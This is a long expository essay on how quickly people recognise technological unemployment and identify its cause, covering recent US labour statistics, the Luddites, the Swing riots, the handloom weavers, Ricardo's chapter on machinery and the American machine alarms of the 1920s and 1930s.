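# How quickly publics recognize technological unemployment as it happens

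## Measuring when people notice that machines are taking jobs

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when labour-saving technology eliminates jobs faster than displaced workers find new ones. The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the term in 1930, but the fear is older. English textile workers broke machines in 1811, and similar alarms followed in the 1930s, around 1960, and after 2022 with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the economic debate is about whether technology destroys more jobs than it creates. A narrower question is how soon people notice when it does destroy jobs, and whether they identify the cause correctly. Workers, voters, economists and governments tend to notice at different times. The delay matters for politics because governments act on the cause they believe in, and more workers can lose their jobs to technology in the meantime.

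Displacement here means that a technology takes over work people were doing, whatever happens to those people next. A typist who moves to another job at the same firm a week after it buys word processors has been displaced but is not unemployed. A country can therefore have a lot of displacement and very little technological unemployment, and people who predict mass joblessness may be wrong even if machines take over as much work as they expect.

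### How a job disappears

A layoff is the most visible way to lose a job to technology. The worker and their colleagues know the date, and the local newspaper may report the layoff. The worker may also know the cause if a machine has taken their place, although employers often give a vaguer reason, such as restructuring.

Attrition, in which a firm shrinks by not replacing people who leave, is harder to notice than layoffs. For example, someone retires, software takes over their work, and the firm doesn't fill the job. The person who left did so for personal reasons and has no grievance. Colleagues may notice an empty desk, but usually only a manager knows that it will stay empty, and why.

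The third possibility is that a job is never created. A growing firm buys software where it would once have hired ten clerks. The ten people who would have got those jobs never find out, and even the employer may not think of the purchase as a decision about jobs.

Official statistics have the same gaps. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) divides departures into layoffs and discharges, which the employer initiates; quits; and "other separations", meaning retirement, death, disability and transfers within a firm. None of these categories shows why an employer cut a post or whether anyone refilled it. The bureau counts a job opening only if the position is open on the last business day of the month, so it doesn't record jobs that employers never planned to create.

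The official definition of unemployment is also narrower than the everyday one. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for it, and either had actively looked within the previous four weeks or were awaiting recall from a layoff. In October 2026 that came to 7.1 million people, of whom 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Most of the rest were entering the labour force or returning to it. Another 6.0 million wanted a job but were not counted, because they had not looked recently or were not available to start. A graduate whose first job went to a machine would be one of the 778,000 unemployed new entrants. If the graduate stopped looking, they would no longer be counted as unemployed, and the unemployment rate would fall slightly.

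### Five dates and two lags

Comparing episodes two centuries apart requires dating the same five events in each. Displacement starts when employers begin using the technology to remove jobs in appreciable numbers, a date historians often establish only long afterwards. Affected workers recognize it when they or their unions say that the technology is taking their work. The wider public recognizes it when a large share of people outside the trade say so too. Experts measure it when they publish an estimate of the jobs lost. Policy begins with the first substantial law or programme in response, not with a speech or a commission of inquiry. Most of these dates are ranges of a few years, and in some episodes one or more of the events never happened.

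The recognition lag is the time from the start of displacement to when a group says that technology is causing it, so each group has its own lag. The lag can be negative, because people sometimes say that machines are taking jobs before many jobs have been lost. The policy lag is the time from public recognition to the first law or programme that responds to the displacement.

### Naming the wrong cause

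People notice job losses more easily than they identify the cause. Misattribution means naming the wrong main cause. People may blame imports, immigrants or a bad employer for the loss of jobs that machines took over, or blame technology for jobs lost for another reason, such as a collapse in demand. A false alarm is an episode in which belief in technological unemployment is widespread but something else is the main cause of joblessness. Machines may still be displacing workers during a false alarm, for example thousands of them while a slump puts millions out of work.

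Researchers can call a belief about job losses a misattribution only if they know the true cause, and often nobody does. For example, a furniture factory might close during a recession, after cheap imports had cut into its sales for years and its surviving competitor had bought automated saws. People could plausibly blame the recession, the imports or the saws. The effects of offshoring, which means moving work to another country within the same firm or to a supplier, are just as hard to separate from those of technology, because offshoring often depends on cheap communications and computing.

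Economists often try to separate such causes by ranking occupations by exposure, the degree to which a given technology can do their tasks, and checking whether employment fell more where exposure was higher. The result depends on how they measure exposure and on what else affected the same occupations in those years. Estimates change as data and methods improve, so a popular belief that seems foolish in one decade can seem more plausible in the next. The term "misattribution" is fair only where the evidence on the main cause is strong, because public opinion can't be judged right or wrong while the cause is in dispute.

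### Could anyone see a million lost jobs?

Suppose technology removed one million American jobs in a year, spread evenly over the months and across the economy. That is about 83,000 jobs a month. The table compares this monthly loss with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for October 2026, first assuming that employers cut jobs only through layoffs, then assuming that they do so only through attrition.

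| Monthly figure | October 2026 | If all by layoff | If all by attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.6 million | up 83,000 (5%) | no change |
| Hires | 5.4 million | no direct change | down 83,000 (1.5%) |
| Unemployed people | 7.1 million | up by at most 83,000 (1.2%) | delayed and indirect |

If technology caused an extra 83,000 layoffs a month, it would account for about one layoff in twenty, which is small compared with the usual changes in the series. Monthly layoffs in October 2026 were 324,000 lower than a year earlier, and with the extra 83,000 they would still have been down by about 240,000. The bureau's routine revision to total separations for September was 81,000, almost the same size as the effect.

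The unemployment rate would not show the effect any more clearly at first. In a labour force of 170.7 million, 83,000 more unemployed people in the first month would raise the rate by 0.05 of a percentage point, about a sixth of the margin of error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 90 percent confidence interval for the monthly change in the rate at about ±0.3 of a point, and for the change in the number of unemployed at about ±425,000. These margins assume an unemployment rate near 6 percent, so they should be somewhat narrower at 4.1 percent.

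The effect on the unemployment rate depends on how fast the displaced workers find new jobs. If none of them did, the extra unemployed would pass 425,000 in the sixth month, and the rate would rise from 4.1 to about 4.7 percent by the end of the year. People would certainly notice that. But if each worker took three months to find a job, the extra unemployment would level off at about 250,000 people, or 0.15 of a percentage point. Three months is plausible, since more than half of the unemployed in October had been out of work for under 15 weeks. In that case, the headline rate would barely rise even though a million people a year were losing their jobs to technology.

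Payrolls offer a better chance, since the margin on their monthly change is only ±122,000. Employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), a wire report from the Associated Press. A loss of 83,000 a month with nothing to offset it would wipe out nearly all of that growth, and within a year economists would be asking why. They might not think of technology, because a payroll total doesn't show what caused it to change. Job growth had slumped to 9,700 a month in 2025, a shortfall of about the same size, and the same report linked it to high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy, which may well be the correct explanation.

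Job losses would be easier to detect if they were concentrated. The bureau singled out an increase of 25,000 layoffs in the information industry that October, while describing layoffs across the whole economy as little changed. Losses too small to find nationally can be obvious in one trade or town, which is one reason affected workers may recognize displacement long before anyone else.

If employers instead removed the same million jobs by attrition alone, layoffs would not rise. Quits and other separations came to about 3.6 million in October, so firms would only have to leave one departure in 44 unfilled. Hires would fall by 1.5 percent. For comparison, the bureau had just revised September's hires by 67,000. In time, just as many people might be out of work, but they would be new graduates, parents returning to work and people whose job search dragged on, and none of them could identify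 the job that was cut.

Some displaced workers would stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate can then fall while jobs disappear. Something like this happened in November 2026, whatever the cause. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, yet the unemployment rate dropped to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. One economist quoted there called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that hardly anyone was left to hire, while others were alarmed. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) noted that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, and that revisions had taken 78,000 jobs off the two previous months. Those revisions were nearly as large as a month's displacement in the example.

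A low layoff rate is therefore weak evidence about whether technology is displacing workers. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, put October's rate of 1 percent near historic lows, but the rate would be low whether technology were displacing nobody or reducing jobs through attrition. Irwin's vacancy figures are more informative. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, white-collar fields that seem vulnerable to AI, and employers who were letting posts lapse would not normally advertise more of them. But these figures cover one month of a noisy series, and the bureau called total openings little changed.

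### How long experts take

Recessions give a rough baseline for how quickly experts recognize an economic change, because one body dates them and publishes its reasons. The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, keeps the accepted chronology for the United States. In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), the committee placed the start of the recession in December 2007, twelve months earlier. Payroll employment had fallen in each of those months for which there were data.

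The committee had reason to wait because economic indicators peaked at different times. Output estimated from spending had grown slightly in the first two quarters of 2008, while output estimated from incomes had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. Other indicators peaked between November 2007 and June 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* gives another reason: statistics take time to compile.

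Other turning points took longer to announce. *Official BCDC Announcements*, a list of the committee's decisions, shows that the committee declared the end of the 2001 recession in July 2003, about 20 months after it happened. The committee announced the June 2009 trough in September 2010, after declining to name one that April.

Economists recognized the 2008 recession before the committee formally declared it, twelve months after it began. Time's *It's a recession! Finally! A real recession!* argued that the committee had spent the time choosing a starting date and that its members probably did not doubt the recession itself. But the committee had a much easier job than anyone trying to detect technological unemployment, because it was looking for a broad fall in activity and did not have to say what caused it. A formal expert finding that technology caused a loss of jobs would probably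 take more than a year, especially if the jobs were lost through attrition.

### What polls can and cannot date

The best evidence for the wider public is a poll repeated with the same wording over many years. It shows what share of people gave a certain answer at a certain time, but not whether they were right, and most respondents have no direct knowledge to draw on. In the example above, a million displaced workers are 0.6 percent of the labour force, so a perfectly representative survey of 1,000 workers would include about six of them.

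The wording of a survey question can shift the measured date of recognition by years. Asking whether robots will take many jobs in the next two decades measures expectation. To measure recognition, the question must be about the present or the recent past. Questions that list automation among possible causes tend to date recognition too early, because people who had never thought of it can pick it. Open questions tend to date it too late. Pollsters often ask people to name the country's most important problem, which measures salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds. Someone who firmly believes that machines are taking jobs may still answer "inflation", or just "unemployment" without naming a cause.

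Researchers need to separate worry about one's own job (personal concern) from worry about jobs in the country as a whole (societal concern), because a worker who feels secure can still be alarmed about the country. People draw on experience when asked about their own workplace but rely heavily on the news when asked about the country, so a rise in societal concern may show when news coverage increased rather than when more workers were displaced. Survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers, can show whether hearing about automation changes what people want from government, but not what they believed beforehand.

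Regular national polling began in the United States only in the mid-1930s, so for earlier episodes historians rely on petitions, riots, newspapers and official inquiries. Petitions are dated and give a cause in the workers' own terms, but the signers had reason to stress grievances that Parliament could remedy. Court and army records often date riots to the day, but motives are harder to recover, because a crowd might break a machine out of hatred for it or to put pressure on its owner over wages. Newspapers show what editors thought worth printing for people who could afford a copy. Inquiries preserve long testimony, sometimes from displaced workers, but officials chose the witnesses and usually began asking after the damage was well advanced.

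All four over-represent people who were organized, literate or violent. They give a fairly good date for recognition among affected workers, but only a loose one for the wider public. Workers in a trade that declined without petitions or violence may still have understood what was happening to them.

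## Mechanization in Britain, 1811 to 1841

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. The Luddites, whose name is now used for anyone hostile to technology, belonged to several trades with different complaints, and only some of them were losing work to machines.

The Nottinghamshire Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames that their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to knit wide sheets of cloth and cut them up into cheap stockings, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, or paid less than the customary rate. In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, skilled men who raised the nap of woollen cloth and trimmed it with heavy shears. Gig mills and shearing frames did that job with far fewer men,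 so the croppers identified the threat to their trade correctly. Lancashire crowds attacked power looms in 1812, but food was very expensive that spring and the country still had few power looms. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on employers when unions were illegal, which describes the knitters better than the croppers.

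The government responded quickly to the riots. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, the army sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. None of these measures addressed displacement, and Parliament had already removed one of the croppers' few defences in 1809 by repealing an old statute against gig mills.

In June 1811 a House of Commons committee considered petitions from cotton weavers in Manchester, Bolton, Paisley and elsewhere. Its reply, printed in the parliamentary record Hansard as *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, accepted that the weavers were in great distress and attributed this to falling sales of cotton goods. The committee rejected every remedy they had suggested, including limits on labour-saving machinery and grants of public money. Its diagnosis was probably right that year, because Napoleon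 had closed much of Europe to British goods and the United States had stopped importing them. Parliament gave much the same answer for the next thirty years, although the main cause of the weavers' distress changed in that time.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence on whether machine-breakers chose the right target comes from farming. Labourers spent the winter threshing grain with flails to separate it from its husks, which provided up to half of their income for the season. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it more quickly after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold.

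In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot in the name of another mythical leader, Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted.

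Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Most of these offered farms that came with a machine or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture, then matched the combined records to a list of riots that other historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. Across the 9,674 parishes in their data, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of the others.

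That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, and some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable, something that influenced where machines went but should have had no other connection with rioting. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their politics. After adjusting for population and other differences, they found that an all-clay parish would have 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no clay. If machines were the only link between soil and riots, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine, about 6.4 extra riots.

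The evidence that machines caused riots is stronger than the evidence on how many they caused. Clay soil did not predict unrest in the decades before 1830, which supports the method. The estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is harder to believe, because it implies that these machines caused about 0.4 riots per parish, when the actual average was 0.31. The likely reason is that most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of these. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each actual machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The simpler correlation, without the soil data, was 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per recorded machine.

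Labourers seem to have correctly identified why they lost their winter work. Caprettini and Voth found that threshing machines were associated with higher unemployment in winter, when labourers would have been threshing, but not in summer. They give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, but the winter average in their summary table is 12.8 percent, so the first two figures probably measure the rise from summer to winter.

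Machines were only one of the labourers' problems. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached the villages. Landowners had also enclosed the common land where many labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep. The link between machines and riots was stronger in districts with more enclosure. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where displaced workers could more easily find other jobs. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because they had too little data to apply the soil method to each group separately.

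### The handloom weavers

Cotton weavers declined over a much longer period. Their trade had first grown because mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful from the 1770s, and merchants needed more people to weave it on handlooms at home. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped, because weaving gave work to spinners who had lost their jobs. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought this led many economists to expect every new machine to be just as painless.

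*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compiles the best surviving figures on what happened next. Most come from series that the statistician George Wood published in 1910. The earnings for 1801 come from a parliamentary report and cover 1797 to 1804, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

| Year | Handloom cotton weavers | Factory weavers | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings |
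|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | no data | no data |
| 1801 | 164,000 | no data | about 27 shillings |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 20 shillings |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | not given |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 8 shillings 3 pence |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 6 shillings 3 pence (1830) |
| 1839 | 135,000 | no data | not given |
| 1850 | 40,000 | no data | not given |

Handloom weavers' earnings fell by 59 percent between 1806 and 1820, while the number of weavers rose by 30 percent. Power looms can't directly explain much of the fall in earnings. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Even if each did the work of four handlooms, which is generous for the early models, they would have replaced the work of fewer than 10,000 weavers in 1813 and about 57,000 in 1820. When machines take over a trade, the number of people in it normally falls. Rising numbers and falling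 pay suggest that people were entering the trade faster than demand for cloth was growing.

The evidence that the power loom harmed handloom weavers is much stronger after 1820. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and by the mid-1820s one boy minding two of them could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Handloom earnings fell by another quarter in the 1820s. The number of handloom weavers held at about 240,000 until 1831, then dropped by more than 100,000 in eight years.

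The number of handloom weavers fell late because they were paid by the piece. An employer who could get cloth more cheaply from a factory could offer them less for each piece instead of dismissing them. Many accepted, so machines reduced their pay long before they reduced their numbers. Low pay also slowed the spread of the machines. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, quotes an official who observed that power looms could already make many fabrics still woven by hand only because the weavers worked for so little. Another official, W. E. Hickson, reported in 1840 that young men were leaving the trade while old weavers with failing sight stayed at the loom. Because the trade shrank by attrition, there was no date on which most of the jobs disappeared.

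### What Parliament was told

The weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage in 1808, before power looms mattered, and a committee unanimously rejected the idea. The first committee to blame the machines was the Select Committee on Emigration, in 1827. In a report excerpted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, it attributed the distress to the change from handlooms to power looms together with a temporary downturn in trade, and saw little hope that a recovery would bring the work back. It still thought that a commercial country should protect such inventions. It proposed raising £75,000 to send about 1,200 families, or 6,000 to 7,000 people, to North America, which would have helped only a small fraction of the weavers.

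Petitions became much larger in the 1830s. Hansard records one from Bolton in March 1834 with 10,000 signatures and another signed by 45 local manufacturers. The Commons appointed a select committee that year and again in 1835. According to Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, the committee gave five causes for the weavers' distress: more machinery, wartime taxation, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and competition among employers with low profits. Most of the committee members who voted favoured a bill to regulate wages, but the House voted 129 to 41 against letting John Maxwell, the committee's chairman, introduce it.

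The bill's opponents did not deny that machines were hurting the weavers. John Bowring, a free-trader who had sat on the committee, said that the handloom weaver was "already beaten out of the field in many articles" and should look for other work. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, argued that a minimum wage would remove none of the five causes and would leave the weavers worse off. Maxwell had already argued that the weavers had nowhere to go, because farming had too many workers and other trades kept newcomers out. By 1835, Parliament's inaction owed more to economic doctrine than to ignorance of the cause.

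The Commons voted for a royal commission on the weavers in July 1837. Five months later, the radical manufacturer John Fielden complained in a debate recorded by Hansard that it had not sent out a single commissioner. The commission finished reporting in 1841, after tens of thousands of weavers had already left the trade. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, it advised that the weavers' best friends were those who would help them move to other work.

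### The rival causes

Weavers and politicians offered many explanations besides machinery, and most were partly right. War and closed export markets explain the crisis of 1811 well, and a collapse in American demand explains the especially bad winter of 1837. Neither explains a decline that continued through good years and bad. Slumps also made the effect of machines harder to see, a problem that recurred during the American alarm over technological unemployment in the 1930s.

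Many people blamed the Corn Laws, which restricted imports of grain from 1815. The laws raised the price of bread and may have reduced foreign demand for British cloth, as Bowring argued, but weavers' earnings had started to fall before 1815. After Parliament repealed the laws in 1846, the number of handloom weavers kept falling, from 53,000 in 1847 to 3,000 in 1862. One of the royal commission's investigators, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, reported that people in a declining woollen district blamed the Corn Laws because the ruin of their trade had followed so soon after them. Weavers also complained about taxes, which reduced what their earnings could buy but do not explain why those earnings were so low.

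The argument that too many people had taken up weaving is strongest for the years before 1820. Looms were cheap and beginners learned quickly, so weaving attracted people with few other options, including Irish migrants. Bowring remarked that Irish settlers in the manufacturing towns soon learned to weave. Hansard records another member of Parliament, Charles Hindley, arguing in December 1837 that Irish competition for work in Manchester was deepening the English weavers' distress. It probably was, but neither man gave a figure for how much. Machinery best explains the fall in pay from the 1820s onwards, which continued although the number of handloom weavers had stopped growing.

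In their petitions, the weavers blamed machinery and bad masters, and Bowring thought their main grievance was dishonest competition between employers. The weavers recognized that they were in trouble long before Parliament acted, but they were less precise about the cause than the farm labourers were.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that view. In "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he wrote that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to them.

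Ricardo had assumed that whatever raised profits would also raise total output, and with it the demand for labour. He now gave an example in which a capitalist keeps his profit while total output and the demand for labour fall. The capitalist, who is both a farmer and a manufacturer, has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the men build a machine, worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of goods as usual. He spends his usual £2,000 of profit on himself, so only £5,500 worth of goods remains to pay wages the following year.

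| | Before the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly output of goods | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is no worse off, and will gain if prices fall, but the money available for wages has dropped by 58 percent. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He did not want to discourage machinery, because he thought higher real profits would lead to more saving and eventually to new jobs, and a country that refused machines would see its capital go abroad. He also admitted that he had made the change sudden to make the principle clear, and that in practice machines arrived gradually and employers often paid for them out of new savings.

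The example depends on the idea that employers pay wages out of a fixed stock of goods. Most economists later abandoned that idea, but they have continued to argue over the example's conclusion. *Ricardo on machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019) lists many participants in the debate, including Knut Wicksell, who argued that wages would fall until employers took the displaced workers back, and Paul Samuelson, who defended Ricardo in the 1980s.

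Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that Ricardo changed his mind because of what was happening to the weavers. They doubt that theory alone persuaded him, since he had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined a committee on poor relief. That August, troops broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, where many handloom workers were angry about their pay. Acemoglu and Johnson use the episode to argue that machines help workers only if they also create new tasks or enough jobs elsewhere, and if workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. Spinning machines had created jobs in weaving, but the power loom had no comparable effect.

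Their account of Ricardo's motives is plausible but circumstantial. They acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Ricardo's chapter does not mention power looms or the weavers' distress, though it does discuss another cause of low wages, the return of soldiers and sailors to the labour market after a war. Only about 11,000 people worked in factory weaving in 1820. The original paper called the weavers' influence likely, but a later summary, Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), presents it as fact.

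### Did wages stagnate for everyone?

While the weavers lost, other workers do not appear to have gained quickly. In *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, Allen (2005) estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the profit rate doubled. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century.

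Gregory Clark, another economic historian, is more optimistic. Acemoglu and Johnson report that Clark's figures show real wages rising by 51 percent between 1815 and 1851, against 25 percent in Allen's. The two largely agree on what employers paid but disagree about prices. Clark originally assumed that bread and flour took up 18.5 percent of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Allen put the share near 30 percent, and Clark's later work moved towards that figure, but they still differ over the price of bread. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda also take a fairly positive view of the period, although their measure, based on farm wages, rose by only 8 to 13 percent between 1770 and 1833.

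All these series show little or no growth until well into the 1810s and steady growth from the late 1830s, so the dispute is mainly about the years between. The weavers' real earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820 on either set of prices. A flat national average does not show that machines were the cause, because the population was growing rapidly and war and bad harvests had raised food prices. Britain had no mass unemployment in these decades, and other industries were taking on workers. The weavers were severely displaced, but most stayed in work at wages that could barely support them.

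### Dates for the British episode

| Event | Handloom weaving | Hand threshing |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement starts | about 1820 | after 1810 |
| Affected workers recognize it | 1812 | 1830 at the latest |
| Wider public recognizes it | 1827 to 1835 | about 1830 |
| Experts measure it | 1910 | no estimate of jobs lost |
| Policy begins | never | never |

Displacement in weaving could have started as early as 1813, when factories first employed a few thousand weavers, or as late as 1824, when power looms were spreading fastest. The start date for threshing is uncertain by about a decade because newspapers recorded so few of the machines.

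The Lancashire attacks of 1812 suggest that some weavers recognized the threat from power looms about eight years before it became serious, which would make the recognition lag negative. Dating recognition to 1812 is doubtful, however, because hunger may have motivated the crowds more than the looms did. The riots of 1830 give only the latest date by which labourers recognized the effect of threshing machines, and they may have understood it for years before they rioted.

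The dates when the wider public recognized the problem are the least certain, because there were no polls. For weaving, they are based on the 1827 emigration committee and the petitions and debates of 1834 and 1835, and for threshing, on publicity about the riots. Ricardo's 1821 chapter shows that a leading economist accepted that machinery could harm workers almost as soon as power looms became important, but he did not estimate how many people the looms had displaced. Wood's 1910 figures are the first full count of the weavers in the sources used here, though an earlier one may exist.

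The policy response is the most certain part of the record. Parliament punished machine-breaking, and its new Poor Law of 1834 made relief harsher, but by 1841 it had passed no substantial measure to help workers displaced by machines.

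## Two American alarms about machines, 1928 to 1940 and 1955 to 1966

Most of Britain stayed in work while handloom weavers lost their trade, but in the United States of the 1930s up to a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and many people blamed machines. A second alarm, about "automation", built up from 1955 and peaked in the early 1960s. Machines were displacing workers in both periods, but most economists now attribute the bulk of the unemployment to weak demand, meaning customers bought too little to keep everyone employed. Both alarms nevertheless began in years when unemployment was low.

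### The alarm before the crash

*Victims of the Machine*, a New Republic editorial from October 1927, contains most of the elements of the later debate. The editors wrote that factories employed about 10 percent fewer workers than in 1919, even though productivity was high and rising. They couldn't explain where the missing workers had gone, since railways, mines and farms were shrinking too. They admitted that the country had no reliable unemployment figures, and asked for public employment exchanges and unemployment insurance.

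On February 26, 1928, the New York Times ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". The reporter, Evan Clark, wrote that "more and more the finger of suspicion points to the machine". History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*, which quotes the article, calls Clark's claim overstated because unemployment was only 4.2 percent. But nobody in 1928 had that figure, which economists estimated later.

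The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main union federation, had its own figures, which looked much worse. In testimony to Congress, printed in *Unemployment in the United States*, the federation described recurring reports of unemployment from the summer of 1927. It put unemployment among union members at 9 percent in June 1929, when industrial production reached a record. Union members worked disproportionately in building and other trades with irregular employment, so the figure is a poor guide to unemployment in the country as a whole. But it may help explain why union leaders were worried well before the stock market crashed in October 1929.

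Only a few years earlier, employers had feared a shortage of workers. Congress restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, and the National Bureau of Economic Research began a study of whether machines could do the work that immigrants had done. By the time Jerome (1934) published the results in *Mechanization in Industry*, the worry had reversed. Jerome recalled that people had begun to ask whether machines were doing their work too well, and that "technological unemployment" had become a common term in the 1920s. Output per factory worker had grown by 3.8 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, compared with 1.7 percent from 1899 to 1914. Clark and the unions were therefore right that factories had changed, even if few people were unemployed as a result.

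### Keynes and the Technocrats

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes attributed technological unemployment to the discovery of ways to save labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this account, whether invention is rapid or slow, it can cause unemployment only if it saves labour faster than new work appears.

Keynes thought technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in advanced countries to rise fourfold to eightfold within a century, and suggested that people might eventually share out the remaining work in a 15-hour week. In the same essay he also blamed the slump partly on the world's banking and monetary system, which he said was keeping interest rates too high.

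Others went further as the Depression deepened. Albert Einstein told reporters that machines were the biggest cause of the slump, according to a headline reproduced in Freethink's *Albert Einstein said automation caused the Great Depression. It didn’t*. In late 1932 newspapers began covering Technocracy, a movement led by the engineer Howard Scott, whose group was surveying American industry from offices at Columbia University. Scott argued that machines had made the price system obsolete. He wanted engineers to run the economy and replace money with certificates for units of energy. The movement had lost most of its credibility by early 1933, after journalists questioned Scott's qualifications and figures, and Columbia cut its ties with him.

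The argument continued after Technocracy collapsed. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, published in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in March 1933, describes sceptics who thought a permanent shortage of jobs was impossible because human wants have no limit. Some of them still thought the short-run effects on displaced workers justified alarm. Jerome reached a similar conclusion the following year.

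### Counting displaced workers

Jerome's researchers collected 356 examples of labour-saving changes from factories and other plants, mostly by visiting them in 1925 and writing to managers in 1928. The changes removed about 5,570 workers from the crews directly affected. Nearly two-thirds of the changes removed fewer than ten workers each. Jerome described this as "nibbling away" at the workforce, which helps explain why people outside a plant rarely noticed.

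Counting the workers who had left missed the jobs that expanding firms never created. Jerome called the labour a firm would otherwise have needed "constructive displacement". In its simplest form, the calculation is:

displacement = output × (old labour per unit − new labour per unit)

The estimate of displacement depends heavily on which year's output goes into the formula. Jerome showed this with an invented industry that employs 100 workers to make 1,000 units in 1927. In 1928 it makes 2,000 units with the same 100 workers, and in 1929 it makes 6,000 units with 150. Employment rises by half over the two years, but the labour needed per unit falls by three quarters. The table gives four defensible estimates of the displacement and the same four calculations for the tire industry.

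| Years compared | Output used | Invented industry, 1927–29 | Tire industry, 1922–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last only | Last year | 450 | 35,888 |
| First and last only | First year | 75 | 13,215 |
| Each year with the one before | Later year of each pair | 250 | 23,826 |
| Each year with the one before | Earlier year of each pair | 100 | 20,684 |

Jerome generally preferred the third method because productivity and output affect each other, and year-by-year comparisons reduce the resulting distortion. Even so, a campaigner and a manufacturer could have quoted tire figures that differed by a factor of almost three without either making a mistake.

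The economist David Weintraub made the most ambitious estimates. He calculated that higher productivity displaced 3,272,000 workers from manufacturing, the main railways and coal mining between 1920 and 1929. Growth in output created work for 2,269,000, leaving a net loss of about a million jobs. That was roughly 2 percent of the national workforce, spread over nine years, and shops and service businesses were hiring in the same period. Weintraub's figures include workers displaced by better management and the closure of inefficient plants, so they overstate the number displaced by machines alone.

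Jerome found no convincing evidence that mechanization was creating an ever larger body of permanently unemployed people, but he found that many displaced workers spent a long time out of work. Three studies followed such workers. In two of them, only about half of those who found new jobs earned as much as before, and in the third a smaller share did.

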